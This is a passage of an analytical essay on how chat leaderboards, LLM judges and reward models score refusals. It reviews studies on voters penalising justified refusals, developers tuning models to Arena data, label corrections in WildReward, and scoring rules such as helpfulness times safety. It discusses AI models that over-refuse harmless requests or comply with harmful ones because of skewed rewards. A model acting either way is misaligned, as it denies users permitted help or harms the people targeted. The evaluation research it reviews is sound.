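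The votes agreed with the safety ratings much better within single comparisons. Clinicians rated the answer they chose as more harmless than the other in 54.0% of 5,162 comparisons, equally harmless in 42.0% and less harmless in 4.0%. When the two ratings differed, clinicians chose the answer they rated safer about 93% of the time (54/58). But in the Arena votes that Zeng and colleagues studied, the toxic response won about 64% of decisive comparisons.

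Some clinicians may have adjusted their ratings to match their votes. But the clinicians also had a patient in mind, whereas an Arena visitor who wants an insulting poem has little reason to think about its target. Preference votes can apparently favor safety when voters care about the people at risk. The study can't show how clinicians feel about refusals, because refusals were rare and explained almost none of the variation in votes.

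Hardly anyone on either side thinks an over-refusal should win. The two sides disagree about justified refusals, and about whether developers and readers will pay attention to a separate safety score when a chat score is easier to find.

### How much tuning to the leaderboard pays

A misleading penalty matters much more because developers care about leaderboards. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined how developers can get a better score by testing many unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publishing only the best. They identified 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4.

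The other is to train on Arena data. The researchers fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the share of Arena data in the mix:

| Share of Arena data | Arena-Hard win rate against Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the knowledge score fell slightly, so the model had become better at Arena-style prompts without becoming more knowledgeable.

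Arena replied that this experiment used 500 fixed prompts and an LLM judge, so it doesn't show how the same training would affect a rating based on human votes. It also estimated that private testing adds only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the gain disappears as new votes come in. Neither side is neutral, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product.

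Arena is right about the experiment's limits, but Arena-Hard scores matter too, because many developers report them. The researchers also did not try to optimize their training, so a determined developer could probably gain more.

Arena's 11-point figure comes from a dispute that isn't about refusals, but it is a useful comparison. Based on the win rates in Pasch's data, an average model would gain about as much if it began answering prompts it used to refuse and those made up a little over 4% of all prompts. New votes wouldn't erase that gain, and the rating would rise whether those prompts were harmless or harmful.

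A developer who tests 20 versions and releases the one with the most votes will tend to pick one that refuses less, other things being equal, even without intending to. Legal and reputational risks discourage this, at least for large companies.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025), a rival leaderboard based on public votes, doesn't share its preference data with outside parties. This makes it harder to train on the prompts, but any developer can still learn from published research that voters dislike refusals. Showdown also lets voters choose "both good" or "both bad" but counts either as half a win for each model, so two justified refusals affect the ratings in the same way as two useless ones.

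### Leaving out refusals, or only the justified ones

The simplest change is to discard every comparison that contains a refusal, as Arena's "Exclude Refusal" category did. But that also removes the deserved penalty for over-refusals.

A better benchmark would separate justified refusals from unjustified ones before scoring them. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) did this in *WildReward* when they trained a reward model on ordinary chat logs, using people's replies to each response as a sign of its quality. They noticed that people often complain when a model correctly refuses a harmful request. A reward model trained on those complaints would learn to give justified refusals low scores.

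Their method works in three steps:

1. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, reads the user's next message and classifies the reaction to the previous response, from rejection to satisfaction.
2. If the reaction is negative, gpt-oss-120b checks whether the response was a refusal.
3. If it was, gpt-oss-120b decides whether the request was harmful. A refusal of a harmful request is justified, so the researchers correct the negative label. A refusal of a safe request is a false refusal and keeps it.

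This corrected about 572 labels in a dataset of 186,000, or 0.3%. The effect on the smaller of their two reward models was enormous:

| Training data | Prefers the refusal when it is right | Prefers the answer when it is right |
|---|---|---|
| With corrected refusals | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without the correction | 28.5% | 97.0% |

Without the correction, the reward model behaved much like an Arena voter and nearly always scored the answer higher than the refusal. The correction raised the share of harmless requests on which the reward model scored an over-refusal higher from 3% to 28%, but average accuracy over the two tests still rose from about 63% to 81%. I am surprised that so few labels made such a difference, and I would want to see the experiment repeated before relying on the exact numbers.

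Peng and colleagues then used their reward model to train Llama 3.1 8B. Its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 33.1 to 41.3 and its Arena-Hard score from 55.7 to 63.5. A developer can therefore stop punishing justified refusals and still get much better chat scores. The tests of the trained model covered maths, knowledge, instruction following and chat but not safety, so it isn't clear whether its own refusals improved.

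A benchmark could sort its votes the same way, dropping those against justified refusals and keeping those against false ones. But the method has no category for borderline requests, so gpt-oss-120b would have to label each one harmful or safe. The ranking would then depend on which refusals that model classifies as justified.

Another option is to reverse votes instead of dropping them. When a clinician voted for one answer but rated the other higher on harmlessness or accuracy, Elhassan and colleagues gave the win to the other answer and recalculated the ranking. Several of the more cautious models moved up. But taken literally, this rule lets a slightly safer answer beat a much more accurate one, and a bare refusal could win because it contains nothing potentially harmful.

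### Asking voters about safety separately

A benchmark could also keep the vote unchanged and add a second question. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) did this for HUMAINE, a leaderboard run by the research company Prolific. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, who each chatted with two anonymous models about a topic of their choice. Participants then said which model was better overall and on four narrower questions, one of which covered trust, ethics and safety.

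Ties made up 65% of the verdicts on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10% of the overall verdicts. A safety ranking would therefore need about 2.6 times as many comparisons to collect the same number of decisive verdicts, because every 100 comparisons would yield 35 instead of 90.

Petrova and colleagues offer two explanations. The models may have become equally safe, or safety may be hard to judge in an open-ended chat. I find the second more convincing. Most conversations were requests for information, and common topics included health, sports and cooking. If participants don't ask for anything harmful, they can't see which model would have helped with it. The question also covers reliability and transparency, so even a decisive verdict could be about a factual mistake.

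The researchers recommend comparing models in scenarios designed to raise sensitive issues. This would give participants something to judge, but someone would have to choose the scenarios, and participants would no longer be judging responses to their own requests.

### Reporting two safety rates beside the chat score

A chat benchmark can score refusals more directly by testing harmful and harmless requests separately, as OR-Bench does, and reporting the rates of harmful compliance and over-refusal next to the chat score. Readers can then decide how much each failure matters for their own use, since a hospital and a novelist might reasonably choose different models from the same results.

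*MemRiskBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, shows that publishing more than one set of scores is practical. By default, it counts a refusal as a failure. A second set of scores counts a refusal as a success in two task categories where refusing is the safe outcome. Comparing the two sets shows how much a model's score depends on how refusals are counted.

Simple rates still miss some important differences. Weidener and colleagues found that half of the 18 frontier models they examined tended to hedge but still help on the riskiest prompts. If a benchmark counts only refusals, this partial compliance scores the same as a full answer. Harmful answers also vary in severity. When Yuan and colleagues graded unsafe answers to biology prompts, 42.7% of those from o3 carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. Two models with the same rate of harmful compliance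 could therefore pose very different risks, so a good report would include severity.

The biggest weakness of this rule is that people may ignore the extra numbers. Many post-training papers already leave out separate safety tests, and a developer who wants an impressive headline will quote only the chat score. The rule works only if the benchmark's makers publish all three numbers together.

### Mentioning safety in the judge's instructions

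Benchmark makers who use an LLM judge can change how it scores refusals by editing its prompt. Feuer and colleagues did so, but their prompt didn't specify how much safety should count, so its weight depended on the judge.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) gives the judge more definite instructions. For prompts that a model should refuse, the judge looks for an immediate, clear refusal with a brief reason and no usable unsafe detail, and penalizes any compliance. For harmless prompts, it looks for a direct, correct answer and penalizes unnecessary refusals. The judge therefore doesn't have to weigh safety against helpfulness.

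However, someone has to sort the prompts first, which isn't easy for borderline requests. The instructions for harmful prompts could also favor a bare refusal over partial compliance, even when the partial answer is safe and people would much prefer it. A judge that looks for an immediate refusal might also be easy to fool with an opening apology, as GPT-4o was.

### Adding prompts where the refusal is right

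A benchmark can also include harmful prompts and mark the refusal as the correct response in advance. *RewardBench* marks the refusal as correct in 490 of its 740 safety pairs and the answer as correct in the other 250. These pairs test judges and reward models, but a chat benchmark could use similar prompts to test chat models.

The refusal is the correct choice in 490 of the 740 *RewardBench* safety pairs, so a judge that always prefers refusals would score 66%, and one that always prefers answers would score 34%. A single accuracy figure could therefore make an overcautious judge look fairly good. If the benchmark had equal numbers of pairs where refusing is correct and pairs where answering is correct, both judges would score 50%.

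*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the test harder by offering four responses instead of two. For each of the 450 safety prompts, one response refuses and three comply. If refusing is always correct, a judge that always prefers refusals would get a perfect score, so the benchmark needs to be read alongside a test for over-refusal. The researchers also took a conservative approach to topics on which users might disagree, which makes the labels more trustworthy but the test less informative about borderline requests, where judges are most likely to differ.

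The leading reward models scored between about 88% and 97% on these safety prompts, but those scores may overstate how reliable they are. *Reward Auditor* (2025), which tests reward models on altered versions of test items, found serious weaknesses on safety in nearly all of them. Good results on fixed pairs may also fail to carry over to training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top reward models, a higher overall *RewardBench* score correlated with worse chat models after training.

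### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI's safe-completion training combines the two qualities in one formula. For each response to a safety-related prompt, Yuan and colleagues calculate the reward as

$$r = h \times s$$

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, both between 0 and 1. A response that fully follows OpenAI's policy gets a safety score of 1, a severe violation gets 0, and a minor one falls in between. Because the two scores are multiplied, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a severe violation.

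A refusal can still earn a reward, because helpfulness includes what Yuan and colleagues call indirect helpfulness, such as explaining the refusal well and suggesting a safe alternative. If a user asks how to break into a neighbour's house, a model might get 0.5 for declining and offering advice on securing the user's own home. A full set of instructions would get 0, because its helpfulness score of 1 is multiplied by a safety score of 0.

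But a bare refusal might score 0 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and 0 × 1 = 0, the same score as the harmful instructions. That makes sense in training, where the aim is to push the model toward better refusals, but in a benchmark it would hide the difference between an unhelpful response and a dangerous one. The result also depends on whose policy defines safety, and a public benchmark would need a policy that competing companies accept.

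When Yuan and colleagues evaluated their finished models, they reported safety and helpfulness separately rather than as a product. They averaged the automatic helpfulness grades over safe responses only.

### Comparing the rules

Suppose a judge grades each response from 0 to 1 and gives every full answer a 1 for quality. The table shows how four rules would score each case. For the product rule, suppose also that a refusal of a harmful request scores 0.5 for helpfulness because it offers an alternative, and that an unnecessary refusal scores 0.2.

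| Case | Helpfulness only | Leave out refusals | Label the right response | Helpfulness × safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request, answered | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Harmless request, refused | 0 | Not counted | 0 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 |
| Harmful request, answered | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Harmful request, refused | 0 | Not counted | 1 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |

Now take 100 prompts, five of them harmful. One model answers everything. A careful model refuses only the five harmful prompts, and an overcautious one also refuses ten harmless prompts. These are their average grades, times 100:

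| Model | Helpfulness only | Leave out refusals | Label the right response | Helpfulness × safety | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always complies | 100 | 100 | 95 | 95 | 100% | 0% |
| Careful | 95 | 100 | 100 | 97.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Overcautious | 85 | 100 | 90 | 89.5 | 0% | 11% |

Only the helpfulness rule ranks the model that always complies above the careful one. Leaving out refusals gives all three models the same score. The other two rules put the careful model first, but they still rank the model that always complies above the overcautious one. If the careful model's refusals were all bare, each scoring 0 for helpfulness, it would score 95 under the product, the same as the model that always complies.

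A rule that scores every response correctly can still produce the wrong ranking if the models differ in quality. Suppose the careful model averages 0.80 on harmless prompts and the model that always complies averages 0.86. With 95 prompts labelled harmless and 5 labelled harmful, the careful model scores 81 (95 × 0.80 + 5) and the other scores 81.7 (95 × 0.86), despite carrying out every harmful request. If only one prompt in 100 were harmful, the model that always complies would need a lead of just over 0.01 on harmless prompts to rank first. The rates of harmful compliance and over-refusal don't depend on the quality of the other answers, which is the main reason to report them separately.
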